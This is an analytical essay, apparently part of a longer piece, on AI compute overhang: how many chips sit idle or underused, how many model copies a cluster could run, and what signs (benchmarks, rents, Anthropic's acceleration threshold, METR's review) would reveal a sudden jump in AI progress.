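Probably only about 12–16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the rest by assuming a delay of three to six months between the sale of a chip and its first use. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale well before the chip reaches a data centre.

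Most of the gap consists of chips waiting to be put into use, and there are many of them because the stock is growing fast. If the stock triples every year and each chip waits three months, about a quarter of all the chips ever sold are waiting at any given time. With a six-month wait, the share is about 40%. A new method could not use these chips at once, but most of them would be running within months.

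A shortage of electricity can lengthen the queue of waiting chips. Andrew Chien of the University of Chicago summed up the industry's complaint in *Facing Computing's Challenges at the End of Technology Scaling* (2025) as "We want to grow, but can't get the power we need!" OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, four million waiting chips would need about 4.5 gigawatts, more than twice OpenAI's whole supply. With little or no extra electricity, a better method gets more out of chips already running, so a power shortage makes such methods more valuable.

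Other chips have electricity but no customer. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply", meaning unsold stock. The Vietnamese news site CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was looking for someone else to rent about 50,000 H200 chips that Anthropic might give up in 2027. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed this. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so even if all 50,000 fell idle, they would be only about 0.3% of the capacity running at the end of 2025.

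### Who uses the busy chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American laboratories had at the end of 2025.

| Laboratory | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 |

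Together they had about 6 million, or roughly 40–50% of the running total. Smaller developers used some of the rest, as did companies that run freely available models or build AI for images, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, also take a large share. Outside estimates from mid-2025 put them at about half of Meta's AI compute.

A method that lets existing services run on less compute can free chips without cutting existing work. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, with nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents for each. If a new method let OpenAI serve the same users with a tenth of the compute, almost 800,000 H100-equivalents would be freed. OpenAI could use them for research or more capable models, though customers who had been running into usage limits might quickly use up much of the freed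 compute.

A new capability with no existing customers has to displace other work. Meta, for instance, would have to accept worse recommendations if it moved the chips it uses for them to something else. Few companies would need to agree. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### A million copies from one cluster

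Suppose a laboratory has finished training a model on a cluster of 100,000 chips and now uses the whole cluster to run copies of it. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and the laboratory gets 40% of that in practice. The cluster then does 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. If the model needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token, the cluster can write

4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 10⁸ tokens a second,

which is enough for a million copies at 100 tokens a second each.

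A million copies would write 6 billion tokens a minute. Ojha reports in *The Compute Crunch* that traffic through OpenAI's service for software developers grew from about 6 billion tokens a minute to 15 billion in five months. That traffic isn't strictly comparable to the copies' output, because much of it is probably text that models read, which takes less time per token than writing. The comparison still suggests that a million copies would be a large addition to the AI work already going on.

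The number of copies can also be estimated from the training run. Training takes about three times as much calculation per token as running the same model, so a cluster that trained on D tokens in T seconds can generate about 3 × D ÷ T tokens a second, whatever the size of the model. With 20 trillion tokens and 100 days of training, the cluster could generate about 7 million tokens a second, enough for 70,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. The example gives a million copies because its cluster could train on 20 trillion tokens in a week.

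devrandom's LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) warns that the chips used to train an AGI could run about a million copies of it as soon as training finishes. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 24,000 chips. If each chip can generate 2,000 tokens a second and each copy needs 40, those chips can run 1.2 million copies. devrandom expects similar ratios to hold for AGI. The copies could divide up work and share whatever any one of them learned, which devrandom thinks would probably make them superintelligent as a group.

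Commenters doubted that last step. One pointed out that combining many copies of GPT-4 had brought only small gains in intelligence. Another noted that a million identical workers might all share blind spots, and that the world already has 8 billion human minds. Others questioned whether the hardware could run so many copies.

### The correction for memory

Each copy of the model keeps a record, called the KV cache, of what it has read and written. The chips have to read this cache from memory again for every new token. Many copies can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own cache, which can become very large during a long task.

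Suppose each chip in the example has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and can read 3,000 GB a second, roughly the figures for an H100. A model that needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP a token uses about 200 billion parameters, which take up 200 GB at one byte each. Spread over 64 chips, they take up about 3 GB on each chip and leave 77 GB for the copies' records.

At 100 tokens a second, a chip can read 30 GB in the hundredth of a second it has for each token. Parameters take up 3 GB of that, and the remaining 27 GB limit how many copies it can run.

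| Record for each copy | Copies whose records fit in memory | Copies the cluster can run at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 7.7 million | 1 million |
| 5 GB | 1.5 million | 540,000 |
| 50 GB | 150,000 | 54,000 |

Arithmetic limits the number of copies only in the first row. With records of 50 GB, the number falls from a million to 54,000. The owners can run all 150,000 copies that fit in memory if they let each one slow down to about 37 tokens a second. These figures also assume that the chips exchange data without delay and that every copy is writing all the time, but real copies spend some of their time reading or waiting for other programs.

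A commenter on devrandom's post considered a more extreme case, a brain-sized model with 100 trillion parameters. Even if each copy's record were only 1% as large as the model, a million copies would need around 10 million chips, which is most of the AI compute running in the world at the end of 2025. *Compute Forecast* also bases its estimate for AI research agents on memory bandwidth, or how fast chips can read their memory, rather than on peak arithmetic speed.

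The same calculation shows how busy chips can be inefficient. With 54,000 copies running, the cluster in the example does only about 2% of the arithmetic it could. If someone found a way to shrink the records from 50 GB to 2.5 GB without making the model worse, the owners could run a million copies on the same chips. That would be a hardware overhang, even though every chip already looked busy.

The practical size of this reserve is less clear. In the discussion of devrandom's post, one participant estimated from AI companies' 2024 prices that chips write tokens only three to ten times more slowly than they read them. Another replied that these prices reflected many short requests and that long ones are much less efficient. This commenter calculated that if all requests were long, a chip writing text could do just 1% of its possible arithmetic. The second estimate has probably become more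 relevant because AI agents now work on long tasks for minutes or hours, although developers have also had time to make the records smaller.

Much less speed is left to gain in training. A run that reaches 40% of its chips' peak speed would be only 2.5 times as fast if it used them perfectly.

### What keeps chips in their present jobs

Memory limits which models a chip can run well, but training also depends on how fast chips can exchange data. A laboratory training one model on thousands of chips must repeatedly combine the updates each chip computes. For a model with 200 billion parameters, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter is 400 GB. A 400-gigabit-per-second link in a data centre can send that in eight seconds, while a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about nine hours. Separate copies of a finished model need to exchange very little data, so scattered chips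 are much more useful for running AI than for training it.

Rental prices reflect this difference. *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes Musk as saying in late November that rents were rising for large training clusters with fast links and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips. Musk was renting out both kinds, so he had reason to understate the fall.

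Specialised chips may be harder to move to a new method. According to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), Groq's chips were gaining use in very fast inference and Cerebras's in large systems built from wafer-sized chips, while Nvidia kept the general market. A chip designed around the transformer could run an improved transformer very well but be nearly useless for a method that works more like a brain. Since most existing AI chips can run many kinds of program, the inflexibility of specialised chips probably matters less than the time engineers would need to write efficient software for an unfamiliar method.

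Contracts can either delay a change of use or bring one about. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had been using for its own models. The deal also covers part of a second site and costs up to $15 billion a year. Second Thoughts says xAI was so far behind that it could not make use of Colossus 1. An ordinary deal therefore moved a very large block of hardware to a company with better models. Some contracts are less flexible. Google's agreement to rent computing power from SpaceX runs until June 2029, while Anthropic's allows cancellation at 90 days' notice from some point after early 2027.

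Governments and suppliers also restrict who can use the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Nvidia told cloud companies at least 51% of their services must go to customers outside China. A server rack that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China. CafeF reports that American export rules had contributed to spare capacity in parts of Asia. Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) suggests that some of the capacity closed to Chinese companies could go to American laboratories. A Chinese laboratory that discovered a better method might therefore have trouble using it on idle chips in a neighbouring country.

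### Scattered and consumer machines

People own vast numbers of graphics cards, and by late 2026 companies were using similar cards for serious AI work. Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards that year because they could not get enough data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware reports that these cards were mostly useful for simpler jobs, such as processing a prompt before another chip generates the answer. This suggests that consumer hardware could help run models but was still a poor substitute for a training cluster.

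One way to work around slow connections is to distribute only part of the work. A commenter on devrandom's post described a system in which millions of copies of a model do their ordinary tasks and occasionally send a few kilobytes of unusually difficult or novel text to a central group of a few thousand chips. These chips, the only ones that need fast links, keep training the model on the new material and send small updates back to every copy.

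The commenter argued that this resembles existing practice in reinforcement learning, where many machines gather experience for one model and some of them run a slightly outdated version. Another participant objected that training a model on one task often makes it worse at unrelated ones. Both agreed that copies of the same model can share updates at least sometimes. Scattered hardware could help improve an existing model this way, but someone would still have to train the first version on a cluster.

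Home computers add little to the overhang for present training methods. Musk said customers were paying more and more for big clusters in late 2026, which they would have little reason to do if large training runs could use scattered machines as cheaply as linked ones. Home computers would matter much more if researchers found a method that learns well on one or a few cards.

### Scarcity in 2026

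Two years after devrandom's warning, AI companies were complaining of the opposite problem, a shortage of computing power. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Second Thoughts attributed the shortage to agents, because a programmer running several at once can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

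In that article, "overhang" means chip factories that could switch to AI chips, digital text ready for training, and office work already done on computers. The article argues that AI companies may use up these reserves over the next few years. The reserves are separate from idle or underused AI chips, and despite its title, the article does not describe the end of the overhang that devrandom had in mind.

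*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), on a Russian technology site, reports that H100 rents fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter and then recovered. By late October, H200 rents were up 160% for the year and H100 rents 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and data from Ornn. The Russian report gives 143% and 54% from the same data, perhaps because of a mix-up between the rise since January and a comparison against expected depreciation. In both reports, H200 rents rose far more than H100 rents. The H200's main advantage over the H100 is more and faster memory, so the difference is consistent with memory being scarcer than arithmetic capacity.

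In November, SpaceX reportedly cut its short-term rental prices for small groups of newer Nvidia chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12. Analysts at New Street Research, quoted by CafeF, said this only brought small customers closer to what large ones already paid. Sam Altman warned around the same time that several chipmakers were counting on the same few buyers, but *Шефът на OpenAI охлади свръхочакванията на производителите на чипове*, on the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg, reports that he still saw demand exceeding supply in the short term.

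Chips can be scarce and devrandom's overhang can still exist. The calculation of a million copies shows what a cluster could run if its owners used it for nothing else, but during a shortage they have many other uses for it. Even after a big training run, the chips stay in use for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

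Owners can still reassign those chips. By the figures in the example, the half of OpenAI's chips used for research could have run about 470,000 copies with 50 GB records at the end of 2025, or 4.7 million with 5 GB records. OpenAI would have had to stop nearly all other research, which it might accept if the copies were better researchers than its staff.

An outsider would have to rent chips at the market price. SpaceX was offering its H200s for 2027 at about $5 an hour each. Byrnes expects someone to train a brain-like AI on ten chips in two weeks, which would cost less than $17,000 at that rate, so a chip shortage would hardly delay the first success. Renting a million chips for a year would cost about $44 billion, close to the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Few newcomers could pay that in advance. But if one chip could run one human-level worker, that worker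 would cost about $5 an hour, less than most skilled people earn, and the owners of busy chips would have a strong reason to switch them to the new method.

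## Signs that a jump is coming or under way

The first signs of a jump on existing hardware would probably appear in research results, then in how companies use their chips, and finally in prices and revenue. Chip sales would show no early sign, because the machines are already running. Many of the early signs are visible only to insiders, and almost all of them could have ordinary causes.

### Small experiments with a growing advantage

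The most useful early sign would be a method whose lead over existing ones widens as researchers test it at larger scales. The transformer showed this pattern in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, but later improvements to it did not.

Suppose a new method doubles efficiency in a training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, triples it at 10²⁰ and raises it 4.5-fold at 10²¹. Its advantage is growing 1.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continues up to 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the compute used for GPT-4, the gain will be about 34-fold. If the growth slows to 1.2-fold per step after the third experiment, the gain will be only 11-fold. Eight H100 chips could finish the largest of the three experiments in about four days, so a small group could learn that its method was unusual long before anyone knew how large the gain would be at 10²⁶ FLOP.

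University researchers would probably publish such a result, and others could then repeat it, but researchers at a company might keep it secret. A bad comparison can also make the new method's lead widen. If researchers choose the old method's settings on small models and never adjust them, the old method may fall further behind as models get larger. The best check is for people who want the old method to win to repeat the comparison.

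### Cheap models and the DeepSeek case

Anyone with a price list and test results can look for a cheap model that matches the best ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months. At that rate, Astra's saving equals just under five months of progress. Astra looks less impressive beside OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because on coding tasks Astra cost about 15% more for a score 7 points higher.

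A lower price for an AI model is only a rough sign of a new method. The company may be selling at a loss, using cheaper chips or accepting a smaller profit. It may also have trained a small model on the output of a stronger one.

The best-known false alarm of this kind came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a freely available reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had said the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million. Many people compared this with the far larger budgets of American companies and concluded that AI might need far fewer chips. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

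The $5.6 million was the estimated cost of renting the chips for one training run. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and the reasoning training, though DeepSeek later put the cost of the reasoning training at only about $294,000.

In an essay that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared V3 with the trend in training costs. He thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a model equal to those should have cost a third to a quarter as much by then. Amodei judged V3 somewhat weaker, which he counted as another factor of two, so about an eighth of the cost would have been normal. Eight times V3's reported cost is $45 million, which is consistent with his statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

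Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But the higher estimates of yearly progress make V3 look even less exceptional. At MIRI's median rate of 16-fold a year, an eightfold saving takes nine months. DeepSeek caught up quickly and cheaply, but R1 did not raise the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's list of record-holding reasoning models, the next after o1 is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025.

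### A sudden fall in the compute for a fixed task

Once a jump is under way, developers should need much less compute to reach a capability they already have. A company could watch for this by training a small model to the same score every three months with its latest methods. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, the compute needed should fall by about 24% each quarter. A tenfold fall in one quarter would then put the company nearly two years ahead of its trend. If efficiency normally improves 16-fold a year, the compute needed should halve each quarter, and the same tenfold fall would put the company only about seven months ahead.

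Eth and Davidson propose that AI companies continuously measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted third parties. They think this could give advance warning of a software intelligence explosion. The main sign would be r above 1, their condition for accelerating progress. Companies can estimate r while people still do most of the research, although r could fall later.

A sudden fall could also come from cleaner training data, a stronger model to learn from, or test questions that leaked into the training text. Companies can rule out some of these causes by repeating the measurement with fixed data and a new test. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't know how much compute a company used.

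### Chips changing jobs

A jump could move chips in either direction between training and inference. A company that finds a much better way to train models might start a new training run on chips that had been serving customers. If its AI becomes good enough to do research, a company might instead stop experiments and use those chips to run copies of the AI.

The company and the owner of the data centre could see chips being moved to different work, but this also happens whenever a company finishes training a model or launches a product. It would be more suspicious if a company turned away paying customers for weeks without releasing anything, though it might just have started a large training run with ordinary methods.

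The number of AI agents a company runs on its own research may be easier to interpret. According to Anthropic's figures, collected by the data site Globaia, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. One month's figure isn't enough to detect a sudden change, but Anthropic gave METR access to data on its spending on agents over time and its training compute in many areas. Outside inspectors can therefore track such changes if a company shares this kind of data with them.

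### A test on the Epoch Capabilities Index

If a new method makes the best available model much better, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should rise faster than usual. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. From 23 April to 3 September 2026, it rose from 162 to 167, which matches the roughly 5 points that the trend predicts for those 133 days.

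In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data.

| Period | Rise in best score | Rise expected at 14 points a year | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April to 3 September 2026 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 3 September to early November 2026 | 7 | about 2.5 | about 4.5 |
| August 2025 to early November 2026 | 24 | about 17.5 | about 6.5 |

The November score is about four months ahead of the trend projected from September. That would be a small jump if real, but Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests. An earlier edition gave GPT-4 a score of 125.8, and the November data give it 122. A change of that size could account for most of the excess.

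The comparison with August 2025 is more reliable because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150 in every edition. By that comparison, the record is between five and six months ahead of trend. Individual scores are still uncertain; Epoch AI's 90% range for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is 142.6 to 147.3. The November result therefore suggests, but does not establish, faster progress. A few more releases should show whether the record stays ahead of trend.

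A large jump would be much easier to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold better training method would add about 15 points in a single release, roughly a year of progress. The index is worse at detecting a change in the pace of progress. If the pace suddenly doubled, the record would gain only about 1.2 extra points a month, and the difference could take four months or more to exceed the usual uncertainty.

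Anyone can run this test, but it doesn't show what caused a rise. A company could have trained the new model with better methods, more compute or both. It could also have tuned the model for the tests in the index.

### Why one benchmark is weak evidence

In the months when the index was rising normally, the best comparable score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.5% to 62.7%. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported 99.9% using its own harness features. Someone who followed only this test would probably have concluded that AI had made a sudden leap.

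Steady improvement can produce the same pattern. Suppose the odds that a model solves a puzzle triple every month. A model that solves 0.5% of the puzzles in March would have solved about 0.02% three months earlier. By June it solves 12%, by early September 63% and by November 97%. The odds grow at the same pace throughout, but the score barely moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off near 100%.

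Companies also work hard on famous tests, so a rapid rise in scores may reflect where they put their effort. The ECI reduces both problems by combining more than fifty benchmarks, but a combined score can hide a jump in one important skill. A model that suddenly became far better at breaking into computers might gain only a few points overall, so forecasters who care about a particular danger need separate tests for it.

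### Rents, revenue and discoveries

A better method can raise or lower the rent for chips. Suppose it cuts the cost of some AI work tenfold. If customers then buy twenty times as much, they need twice as many chips, and rents rise. If they buy only five times as much, they need half as many, and rents fall. Investors who sold Nvidia shares after R1 expected something like the second outcome, but by late 2026 strong demand had raised rents sharply.

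The rent for old chips compared with new ones is more informative. Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so a sudden rise in their relative rent could mean someone had found a good use for them. In 2026, rents for the H200 rose far more than for the older H100, which looks more like a shortage of fast memory. Export rules, delayed deliveries and power shortages can also change rents. Rents would respond to a jump only after companies had started to act on it.

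Revenue is an even later sign of a jump. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. The total grew faster because Anthropic became a larger part of it, not because either Anthropic or OpenAI sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year all along, and Anthropic about tenfold.

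This effect can be strong. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

A faster rate of discovery would be more direct evidence that better AI was changing the world. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush at METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate. Such counts depend on what people choose to publish and when. If a company releases a year's results on one day, the count jumps even if the company's AI has not suddenly improved.

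### Anthropic's threshold

The most detailed public evidence of acceleration concerns Anthropic, and nearly all of it depends on the company's own data. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from extra compute or other inputs.

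In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, and in September it said it had not met that threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version of the August document put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but thought the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so the public statement made the result sound more settled than it was.

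By early November, Anthropic had said in documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

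### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task after a general request and a person approves the result. The company divides its work into 378 kinds of task and rates each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). According to Globaia, the share that Claude led was 1% in March 2026, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. No kind of task was fully automated.

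A small improvement in Claude could have caused the fourfold rise in the index in May. The index counts only tasks that reach the "leads" level, and many could have been just below it in April. Claude also rates the tasks. Its ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, which suggests that the categories are vague but doesn't show that Claude is biased.

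An index of who does the work can't measure how fast the work goes. If Claude leads all the easy tasks and people still lead the slow ones, progress may hardly speed up. The index is still useful as an early sign because it could show nearly full automation before the effect appears in released models.

Estimates based on staff productivity are harder to trust. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own gain from its best internal model at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR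 treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain need not speed up the whole company. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

### METR's look inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards.

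| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same question with other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own figure when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October, mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. This fits a gain from better methods, but Anthropic's compute was still growing, so it is not evidence of what would happen on fixed hardware.

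Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower result for all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been scored too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, its trend would also rise faster than the frontier's. That may partly explain why the public record was still on trend in September.

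The size of the speed-up also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, considers the opposite possibility for a different measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete. If reinforcement learning temporarily cut the doubling time from seven months to three and a half during 2024 and 2025, models gained about two extra years of progress without faster growth in compute, and the "normal" rate already includes a burst from a new method.

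METR could not tell whether the speed-up was a single step or the beginning of a feedback loop. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calculates that 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the October pace continues. If each gain speeds up the next, the group estimates four to five years. Globaia also cites writers at Scheme, who note that a single larger training run could have produced much of the rise. Later scores should help show which explanation is right, because after a single step, progress would stay at about 29 points a year or slow again, while a feedback loop would keep making it faster.

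### What outsiders can't see

METR's best-known test is now too easy to reveal a large jump. It measures an AI model's "time horizon", or how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The leading horizon was about 17 hours in April 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. At the recent doubling time of 129 days, the horizon would have passed 50 hours by early November. The test could not measure most of a further tenfold jump, which would equal about fourteen months of progress at that rate.

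Public indexes also leave out models that companies use but haven't released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more convincing. During a real jump, the most important evidence might stay inside one company for months.

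Methods can stay secret for longer. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster.

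His concern is reasonable, since publishing a method could let every company with chips make the same jump. But acting on it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Nobody outside can check its reasons.

Governments that track only hardware would have even less warning. Eth and Davidson point out that measures based on computing power would quickly become outdated if software progressed rapidly. They recommend following companies' research progress and testing the most powerful models the companies use internally.

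### Whether people would agree on an alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign would make everyone agree that AGI was close. In his view, a fire alarm matters less as evidence of fire than as permission to leave without looking foolish. In an experiment he cited, people who were alone when smoke entered a room reported it 75% of the time, but someone reported it in only 38% of groups of three. Each person saw the others staying calm and took that as a reason not to worry.

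He expected AI researchers to behave similarly, because they would have no shared signal that made it socially acceptable to be concerned. Even people close to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later.

Katja Grace replied in 2021 that fire alarms are a poor model for how people respond to large risks. People have often acted on such risks without a single agreed signal, through arguments, research and public pressure. Another option is to define the alarm before anyone has a reason to deny it, as Anthropic tried to do with its threshold.

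The events of autumn 2026 give some support to both sides. Anthropic had set a numerical threshold, but people disagreed about whether the company had reached it, and only Anthropic's own policy made it binding. METR's findings surprised some researchers and seemed obvious to others. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

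Still, people acted before there was agreement. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, while METR was still collecting data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia head Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.
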